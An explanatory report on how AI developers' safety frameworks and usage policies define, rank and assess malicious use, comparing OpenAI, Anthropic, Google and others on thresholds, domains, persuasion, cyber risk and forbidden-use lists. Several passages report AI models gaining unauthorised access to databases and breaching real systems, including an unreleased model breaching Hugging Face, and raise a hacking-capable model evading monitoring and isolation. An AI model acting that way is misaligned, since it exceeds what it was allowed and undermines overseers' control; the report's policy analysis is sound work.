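# How AI developers' safety frameworks define and assess malicious use

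## The documents in which developers address malicious use

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write software, summarise research and answer technical questions in almost every field. These abilities can also help people do harm. Criminals already use AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report also says that in 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

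Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish several kinds of documents on the harmful uses they guard against. The best known is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it identifies, tests for and limits the most severe risks of its models. The rest of a developer's position on malicious use is in its usage policy, the system cards or risk reports for its models, and its threat reports.

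### Malicious use, malfunction and misalignment

Malicious use, or misuse, is the use of an AI system by a person or group who intends harm, or who knowingly breaks the developer's rules to cause it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from systemic risks, such as job losses, which follow from wide adoption of AI, and from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Malfunctions include a chatbot inventing a legal citation and, in their classification, scenarios in which AI systems escape anyone's control. A model's tendency to act against what people intend is usually called *misalignment*.

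Malicious use and misbehaviour by the model itself need different safeguards. Closing an account can stop a criminal from using a model, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves for an honest customer. Some developers organise their frameworks around this distinction. Google DeepMind has separate sets of thresholds for misuse and misalignment, and xAI divides its risks into malicious use and loss of control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes both approaches. It is a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks.

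Real incidents can be harder to classify by cause. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases, a risk that was hypothetical until recently. A thief might direct a model to break into a database, an honest user might give it a careless instruction, or the model might work around a restriction on its own. In each case, the owner suffers the same intrusion and the model needs the same skills. One threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, covers models with enough access and independence to carry out grave sabotage if directed towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently". An employee who secretly trained a model to corrupt its successors would be a malicious user, and a training error with the same result would be an accident, but this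 threshold covers both.

### Four kinds of document

Developers give their safety frameworks different names: Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these frameworks, they share a common core. They define levels of ability that would make a model dangerous, commit the developer to testing whether a model has reached them, and specify what happens if it has. However, METR found such levels in only nine of the twelve frameworks it compared; the exceptions were those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

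The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a safety framework as an extra layer of scrutiny, on top of ordinary risk management, for the most severe, large-scale risks. The Forum also observes that these frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than their counterparts in other industries do. Aviation safety, for example, deals mainly with unintended failures, while a framework has to account for adversaries who adapt.

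The *usage policy* is the developer's set of rules for its customers. It covers everyday harms as well as severe ones, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers commonly publish one with a new model. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic writes that the policy focuses on catastrophic risks, while "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". So if the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention romance scams, that doesn't mean Anthropic tolerates them. The same applies to other developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that existing frameworks give little emphasis to unlawful surveillance or to sexual images made without a person's consent, although both are prominent harms. Cohere, however, includes child sexual exploitation in its framework.

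The two documents also depend on each other. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers either restrict what a model will do or quickly detect and act on violations of the usage policy, and that they make a strong case that users cannot easily get around these measures. For models that could automate AI research, it says developers will probably also need an internal usage policy, with controls that bind even the chief executive. Usage rules for customers are therefore part of the defence against catastrophe, and anyone who changes one document has to check the other.

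A *system card* (or model card) covers a single model, unlike policies of this kind, which apply to many. Developers usually publish it when they release the model. It gives the results of the tests they ran beforehand, along with basic facts about training and known limitations. Readers can use it to see whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and how the model did.

Anthropic has added a longer document, the *risk report*, which became a requirement with the third major version of its policy in February 2026. In it, Anthropic has to explain how the model's abilities, the ways people might abuse them and the protections in place fit together, estimate the overall level of risk, and say whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. This broader assessment matters for malicious use because readers can't judge from a high score on a test of dangerous biology knowledge alone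 how likely anyone is to get that knowledge out of the finished product. Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed, for instance on training methods, and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

A *threat report* is a developer's account of misuse that it has found and stopped on its own services. Threat reports describe what people did with a model, whereas frameworks rely largely on forecasts of what people might do. Bengio and colleagues conclude, partly from companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. However, a developer can report only the misuse it notices, and it can't monitor open-weight models that people download and run on their own machines.

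Developers can change the other documents based on what they learn from real misuse. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers study how people use their released models in order to discover severe risks that their frameworks do not yet cover.

### The basic terms

A few terms recur throughout these documents. Most of them can be illustrated by Anthropic's concern that a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

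That concern is a short *threat model*, a description of who might cause a harm, how, and where the AI system would help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start with a catastrophe and ask how a model could contribute to it, or start with a model's abilities and ask who could abuse them.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives very little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people perform a task with the model and how they perform it with, for example, only an internet connection.

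A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which a framework requires the developer to adopt stronger safeguards. Setting thresholds lets a company plan for dangers that no current model poses without putting all the safeguards in place in advance. The approach depends heavily on how the company words each threshold and tests for it.

A *safeguard* is any measure that makes misuse harder. For the weapons case, Anthropic lists classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), access controls, and security against theft of the model. Other common safeguards are training a model to refuse harmful requests and closing the accounts of people who make them. Each of these sometimes fails, so developers combine several in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

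*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find harmful abilities or weak safeguards. A red team can adapt to the system it is testing, unlike a fixed set of questions. But finding nothing does not show that the system is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when the testers have limited access or resources.

*Dual use* describes knowledge or tasks that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological research skills, which speed up drug discovery but could also make it easier to develop a weapon. A filter strict enough to stop everyone seeking to cause harm will also block some legitimate research. To address this, Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from its classifiers, which means it must also decide which users to trust.

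### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Researchers were studying the malicious use of AI well before chatbots reached the general public. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which forecasts harmful uses of AI and discusses how to prevent and mitigate them. Its 26 authors came from universities, security think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a civil-liberties group), OpenAI and other organizations. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped to found Anthropic.

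METR introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. The concept draws on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security, where organisations already separated manageable risks from those that call for exceptional precautions.

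Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, promising to publish their own safety frameworks, and four more signed later. As of December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight signatories. According to the index, six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

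The number has barely changed since. Zhu still counted twelve developers in September 2026. The Frontier Model Forum says there are "more than a dozen" but does not list them all, so twelve is the safer figure. The text of the documents has changed, however. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Comparisons therefore go out of date quickly. Both METR's study of December 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report* describe version 2.2 of that policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with a differently organised one.

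Some of these promises are now legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places additional obligations on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Singer and colleagues describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. In their account, the state trusts companies to design their own practices and gives public bodies the power to check what they claim.

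New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that Representative Lori Trahan had released an updated FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would set a national minimum for AI legislation.

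The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety provisions must maintain a framework and send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models. A signatory could do this without publishing its framework, in which case a public count would miss it.

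Developers responded to the approaching deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

Because of regulation, Anthropic now has two safety frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without the specific thresholds that statutes attach to the term. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers the statutory requirements and, by Zhu's account, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anyone assessing Anthropic's commitments on malicious use therefore has to read both documents and check which definition of catastrophic risk each one uses.

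## Deciding which harms are severe enough to enter the framework

A developer drafting a safety framework must first decide which harms it will cover. Usage policies and monitoring after release deal with the harms left out, but neither sets a capability level that would stop a launch.

OpenAI publishes criteria for choosing which harms to include. Anthropic relies on the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic", and Google on the word "severe". California law adds figures for deaths and damage.

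### OpenAI's five criteria

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, lists three "Tracked Categories" of abilities that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies only if the risk it creates meets all five of the following criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework.

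For a severe harm to count as *plausible*, OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable it. This requirement excludes the earlier framework's category for "unknown unknowns", since nobody can trace the path to a harm that nobody has thought of. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique published on a discussion forum, welcomes the category's removal, arguing that it never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

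The harm must be *measurable*, meaning that tests whose results closely track the potential for it exist or are feasible. This criterion is separate from severity. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to "Research Categories", a lower tier that it studies without setting thresholds, even though a nuclear explosion could kill thousands of people. It explained that the necessary expertise is largely classified, that builders face physical barriers such as getting fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

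OpenAI's "severe" criterion requires that at least one plausible threat model end in severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the threshold.

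The outcome must be *net new*, meaning that people could not bring it about with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, without frontier AI. The comparison includes scale, cost and the type of attacker, so an old crime can count as new. Ransomware existed well before 2021, for example, but one unskilled person attacking a thousand hospitals at once would be new. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the best tools of the day, the baseline would rise with every release, and the extra danger from any single model could always look small.

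The harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel its severe effects as soon as it happens, or that those effects are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them. A harm that builds slowly enough for banks, courts or regulators to respond is unlikely to qualify, however large it eventually becomes.

OpenAI applies these criteria as part of what it calls a holistic assessment. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI briefly explains the changes it made in 2025. For instance, it separated self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy because it saw a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It doesn't give a score for each category on each criterion, so outsiders can't retrace how it reached its decisions.

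### How many deaths and how many dollars

OpenAI sets a much lower bar in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published on May 28, 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The document covers, among other risks, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote this definition to satisfy SB 53, under which the document serves as the company's official framework.

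The Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of casualties is at least twenty times the legal figure for deaths, and its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is at least a hundred times the legal figure for damage. An attack that killed 300 people would count as severe in the governance framework but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's definition. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires, but the governance framework covers much smaller harms.

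The definitions also differ in how they add harms together. The governance framework refers to losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework gives a total without that restriction, although its fifth criterion has a similar effect by excluding slow harms that someone can remedy.

Anthropic avoids numerical thresholds in its voluntary policy. Version 3.4 uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The only concrete benchmark is for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the policy refers to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

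Google doesn't give a number for severe harm either. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "Critical Capability Levels" at the points where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. In April 2026 it introduced a lower set of "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the risk of a misaligned model, and Google says it may add others. Without a number, readers cannot tell where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

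A numerical threshold makes a framework easier to judge, because a critic can point to it and ask why a developer left out a scenario in which 500 people die. But nobody can forecast whether a model will contribute to 45 deaths or 55, so in practice analysts use the number as a guide to the scale of scenario to consider. A definition in words lets a developer decide whether to include harms that are hard to count.

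### Which domains the frameworks cover

The table compares five documents from three developers. Its columns follow the EU Code of Practice, which lists four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table leaves out loss of control, which mainly concerns the model's own behaviour, and splits CBRN in two because developers treat its parts differently.

| Document | Bar for severity | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattack | Manipulation |
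|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Research only | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Yes | Yes, without specific tiers | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe", no figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory |
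| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning | Yes | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Statutory definitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in Anthropic's summary |

All five frameworks include chemical and biological weapons, but they agree less on which other harms to include. OpenAI and Anthropic each cover more harms in the documents they wrote for regulators than in their voluntary ones.

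Including a harm in a framework can also involve very different amounts of work. OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological weapons under the CBRN heading in its governance framework, but its middle and upper danger tiers for this category refer only to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeats its earlier explanation about classified information and promises further research. Google defines a single critical level for the whole CBRN domain.

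Some developers' frameworks also cover harms short of catastrophe. METR observes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise domain-specific risks. Cohere's inclusion of child sexual exploitation fits that approach.

### The disagreement over persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous ability until April 2025, when it removed the category. It said that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI continued to address the problem in other ways, pointing to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

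Google reached the opposite conclusion and set a critical level for harmful manipulation. By Google's definition, a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

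OpenAI has since brought the subject back in its governance framework, which describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI has set no tiers for it and, unlike with the document's other three risks, doesn't yet estimate its severity or probability. The company still believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its position on how to handle the risk has therefore changed much less than the risk's return to the list suggests.

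Part of the disagreement comes from how developers measure severity. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and money. A rigged election might cause no measurable harm of these kinds, even if it put the wrong government in power. Google doesn't quantify "severe", so the same election can qualify under its framework.

The two companies also treat slow harm differently. Google accepts that manipulation does damage more slowly and that society can defend itself, and cites both as reasons against very costly security for models capable of it. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, similar points would count against listing the risk at all. Google's approach has the advantage that researchers keep testing models for the ability to manipulate while they learn how dangerous it is.

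Finally, the word "manipulation" covers two threat models. OpenAI's examples are mostly coordinated campaigns, while Google's level concerns what happens between a person and the model over a conversation. OpenAI's case for monitoring is strong for campaigns, because a single political message may be legitimate and investigators may recognise an influence operation only when they see how many accounts are sending it. The case is weaker for conversations, because researchers can measure before release how much talking to a model changes what people believe or do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. It agrees with dropping the category and expresses little worry about models changing people's views, but some worry about manipulation and deception. Monitoring also can't cover open-weight models.

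### The missing cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy

OpenAI and Google both treat cyberattack as a separate domain. OpenAI argues that a model that automates attacks could upset the current balance between attackers and defenders, and that one able to break into almost any software might allow a single actor to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It also argues that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get around the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

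Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None is specific to cyberattack, and Anthropic doesn't explain that particular omission in the policy. It says more generally that it wants to keep the document focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Similarly, when Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy, it said it had concentrated on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks.

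Anthropic probably sees hacking on its own as less likely to cause existential or world-destabilising harm than the four dangers it lists, but this is an inference, and two of the company's other publications complicate it. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, with a tiered system for evaluating models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for legislation, lists cyber risk among four kinds of catastrophic risk that the law should address. Anthropic evidently considers cyberattacks dangerous enough to regulate, even though its voluntary policy sets no threshold for them.

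The voluntary policy does cover cyberattacks indirectly. Once models can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that using or stealing these models would not make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by hacking or other means. However, a model could become very capable at hacking long before this recommendation applies. It applies only when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably linked to automation.

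A dedicated threshold can lead a developer to restrict work on a model, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. On August 7 the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached Critical, the higher of its two capability levels for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by requiring its strictest security for work involving Astra, keeping a significant number of the model's workloads paused until they met the new standard, and extending monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 further tests had convinced the company that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold.

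OpenAI was responding both to the threshold and to an incident in which another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Still, it had a published threshold to compare Astra with, and a commitment to act if a model reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found evidence of its models breaching real-world systems during evaluations, so the omission in Anthropic's policy does not reflect a lack of hacking ability in its models.

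Google, however, notes that automated defence and social adaptation could offset some of the danger if a model with strong cyber skills were stolen, and it therefore advises against the most expensive security. Listing cyber in a framework also achieves little if the developer words the threshold badly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's lower cyber level vague and points out that this threshold depends on automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could automate their work.

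### A wave of small frauds

A hypothetical case shows how these tests apply to a widespread but moderate harm. Suppose criminals use a model to write personalised scam messages and hold conversations with the people who reply. Over a year they take $500 each from four million victims, or $2 billion in total. No one dies, and most victims recover financially.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably exclude this wave of fraud. The case is plausible because the causal pathway is easy to describe. Testers could measure how convincing a model's messages are, though it is less certain that the results would track actual losses. Fraud is an old crime, but the wave might count as net new if nobody in 2021 could have run it so cheaply or on such a scale. It clearly fails on severity, because "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, which is about a hundred times the $2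 billion lost here and would require 400 million victims.

Even if a drafter lowered the financial bar, fraud might still fail to meet the fifth criterion. Each victim feels the loss at once, but the severe harm in OpenAI's sense is the total, which accumulates over months. During that time banks can block payments, police can warn the public, and OpenAI can close accounts.

The case is closer under the governance framework. The total loss is twice the legal figure of $1 billion, but it comes from four million separate thefts, and OpenAI refers to losses from a single incident. The result therefore depends on whether the whole campaign counts as one incident. The fraud also fits poorly into the four risk categories. It isn't a sophisticated cyberattack, and OpenAI's examples of manipulation concern public opinion and democratic processes. The fraud would fit better if no human had directed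 it, because the loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it.

Under the plain meaning of Anthropic's wording, a wave of $500 losses belongs with the usage policy because it does not threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems.

Google's framework leaves the most room to argue that many small losses add up to severe harm, because it refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" and does not require a single incident. A model that talks people out of their savings might also meet its description of harmful manipulation, if Google counted personal finance as a high-stakes context. But the framework gives no figure for severity, so Google's own reviewers would decide. Such a case would fit best in Google's lower tier, for significant harm, but that tier doesn't yet cover cyberattack or manipulation.

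Losses from ordinary fraud could matter a great deal to the victims, and together they could exceed the damage from an attack that qualifies for the framework. But all four tests give weight to concentration, irreversibility or extreme scale, and ordinary fraud usually has none of these.

### The case for a short list and the case against

The best argument for a short list is that each harm on it takes a lot of work if the developer takes it seriously. Staff have to build a threat model, design and repeat the tests, prepare safeguards and document whether they work. Astra's monitoring bill gives some idea of the cost once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework also calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A halt makes sense for a model that could help create a new pandemic agent, but it would be out of proportion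 for one that could help write scam messages. A company that had promised to halt over scam messages would be under pressure to ignore its own rule.

A short list also suits harms that must be prevented the first time. When people use a model for petty fraud, the developer can learn from early cases and adjust its filters, but it cannot plan to learn from the first engineered epidemic. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that even biological and cyber misuse may be relatively manageable when the developer can withdraw a model, since small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse. That assumption is optimistic for biology, where the first serious attack to succeed could itself be catastrophic.

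One objection to these criteria is that requiring harms to be measurable favours those for which researchers already have good tests. A developer could neglect a grave danger because it is hard to study, and it would then remain hard to study. OpenAI's research tier reduces this problem, since the company commits to developing threat models and tests for the categories in it. But OpenAI lists only potential responses for these categories and sets no thresholds that would oblige it to act.

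Rules about single incidents and sudden effects have a similar bias. They suit explosions, epidemics and attacks on power grids, but fit badly with fraud, surveillance or political manipulation, where the damage builds up through many small acts. A developer may have strong usage rules and skilled investigators for these slower harms, but if its framework excludes them, the framework does not commit it in advance to test for them or to delay a model that fails. Evidence from real use is needed to determine whether everyday misuse is the larger problem.

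The developer also decides which harms its framework covers, and can change that decision. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list using criteria it introduced in the same document. The reasons may be sound, but a company can meet its commitments more easily if it has fewer of them. SB 53 limits this freedom because OpenAI cannot raise the law's $1 billion threshold by revising its own framework.

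Google's lower tier and OpenAI's research categories both suggest a compromise, in which a developer studies more harms than it is ready to stop a launch for. For cases like the fraud wave, such a tier would be most useful if the developer also stated what evidence would move a harm to a higher tier. A simpler way to reduce the drawbacks of a short list is to record which criterion each excluded harm failed and which team or document now deals with it. OpenAI did roughly this for persuasion, so critics could examine its reasoning. Anthropic has not done this for cyberattacks in its voluntary policy, so readers have to piece together its position from other documents.

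## Writing the list of forbidden uses

Most of the harms that a developer leaves out of its safety framework, such as ordinary fraud and harassment, end up in its usage policy. In writing that policy, the developer decides which uses to name, how finely to divide them, what turns a permitted request into a forbidden one, and who can get an exception.

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their lists in late 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an online record of the document's versions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 17, 2024. Meta attaches an acceptable use policy, a common name for these documents, to the licence for its downloadable Llama models.

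### Which uses the developers name

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid child sexual abuse material, fraud, attacks on other people's computer systems, terrorism, the promotion of self-harm, and sexual images made without a person's consent. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids terrorism and child exploitation.

Google's list doesn't name weapons, but asking its models for help with a bomb would probably break its rules on illegal activities, terrorism or violence. Those rules cover most people who want a weapon, but it's unclear whether they apply to a licensed arms manufacturer.

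The table compares how much detail each company gives. The number of rules is only a rough guide, since one broad rule can cover as much as several narrow ones.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Four rules | Six rules, including on fiction and roleplay | One rule |
| Weapons | One rule, covering conventional and CBRN weapons and explosives | Six rules | Not named |
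| Cyberattack | One rule on damaging or breaching others' systems | Eight rules, six of them limited to unauthorised activity | Rules on malware, phishing and disruption |
| Fraud | One rule | Nine rules on fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices | One rule, plus others on deception |
| Surveillance | Five rules on biometrics, profiling and inferring emotions | Nine rules, including on censorship and policing | One rule on tracking people without consent |
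| Elections | All campaigning and lobbying, as well as interference | Five rules on deception, disruption and voter suppression | One rule on misleading claims |
| Training other models on outputs | Forbidden if the new model would compete with OpenAI's | Forbidden without permission | Not named |

The companies differ most over elections. OpenAI bans political campaigning, so a volunteer probably cannot use ChatGPT to write an honest leaflet for a candidate. Anthropic and Google would allow the leaflet, because their rules target deception. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on political content in 2025 after users complained that it limited legitimate research and writing.

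The rules on copying a model concern *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. OpenAI justifies its rule on safety grounds, arguing that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. However, the rule covers only models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. It would not cover a dangerous model that didn't compete with OpenAI, so the wording fits a commercial motive at least as well as a safety one. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company prohibited distillation for Llama 2 and Llama 3 but has allowed it since Llama 3.1, provided that anyone who distributes the new model puts "Llama" at the start of its name.

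A company can lengthen its list without forbidding more. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that its December 2024 rewrite added clearer examples but no new rules. Anthropic said in its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) that it had added a separate section on computer and network attacks because AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, created new risks of large-scale abuse. Detailed rules make it clearer to customers what is forbidden and give reviewers specific wording to cite. They also encourage people to argue that anything missing from the list is allowed, which may be why all three companies introduce their examples with "including" or "this includes".

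### How the lists compared in 2024 and 2025

The most detailed comparison of these policies, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), is now more than two years old. It covers the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Klyman read each one line by line and recorded every distinct use it prohibited, arriving at 127 categories. Anthropic's policy had the most, with 69, followed by OpenAI's and Cohere's with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, prohibited only six.

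Misinformation and harassment were the most common categories, each appearing in 26 of the 30 policies. Child abuse material, privacy and discrimination each appeared in 21. Only nine developers named political content, and only seven named weapons or surveillance. Rules against copying were much more common. Six developers prohibited training models on their outputs, and another 16, including OpenAI and Google, prohibited using their models to build a competing service.

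Klyman suggests that developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm, since more of them named misinformation than child abuse material. The counts are weak evidence for this because all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content in general, so the nine developers that did not mention child abuse material had still banned it. Misinformation is often legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it.

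*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares terms from November 2025 for a smaller group of five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI. It sorts their rules into 15 categories, only four of which appear in all five developers' terms: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the developer's platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules on weapons.

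This comparison is more reliable on the policies' headings than on what the policies forbid, because Davidson and colleagues took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. For example, they record no Google rule against compromising computer systems, although Google's policy forbids malware and disruption of other people's infrastructure.

The most useful case in Davidson and colleagues' study concerns xAI's chatbot, Grok. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. The study cites an estimate of at least 20,000 images since December 25, 2025. xAI's terms had no specific rule on such images of adults. They did forbid the sexual exploitation of children, but that rule did not stop users from making sexual images of children. The study also found no specific rule on non-consensual images of adults in Anthropic's terms,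 though Anthropic's current policy has one.

### Intent, content and consequence

Developers can define a forbidden use by users' intent, the output they request, or the likely consequences, and each definition leads to different mistakes.

Four of Google's five rules on misinformation and misrepresentation apply only when someone acts "in order to deceive". This exempts satire and honest mistakes. But a developer sees what people type and has to guess why. A scammer can get the same help as a real trainer by claiming to be writing training material for bank staff, while a novelist who wants a convincing letter from a con artist may look like a scammer.

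Anthropic uses a content rule when it forbids people to "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts". Reviewers can apply this rule without knowing anything about the user, so it is easier to enforce consistently. But it also blocks harmless and even beneficial uses. Klyman points out that sex workers might face less harassment if they could use a chatbot to deal with clients, which bans on sexual content prevent, and that bans on drug-related content can hinder services that try to make drug use less dangerous. Content rules also miss harmful requests that look ordinary, such as a polite payment reminder for a fake invoice.

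Meta's policy for Llama 2 included a rule based on consequences, which prohibited assistance with activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals" and gave the operation of heavy machinery as an example. Klyman describes a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Meta could plausibly accuse the company of breaking the rule, even if the robot were safe. But a developer that reads such a rule narrowly misses requests that become dangerous only through what someone does later.

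Many rules combine these approaches. OpenAI forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so a reviewer has to consider the image, whether the person consented, and the likely effect on viewers. A content rule makes most sense for material with no legitimate use, such as child sexual abuse material. Persuasive writing is usually harmless, so a drafter generally has to consider its purpose, even though purpose is hard to prove.

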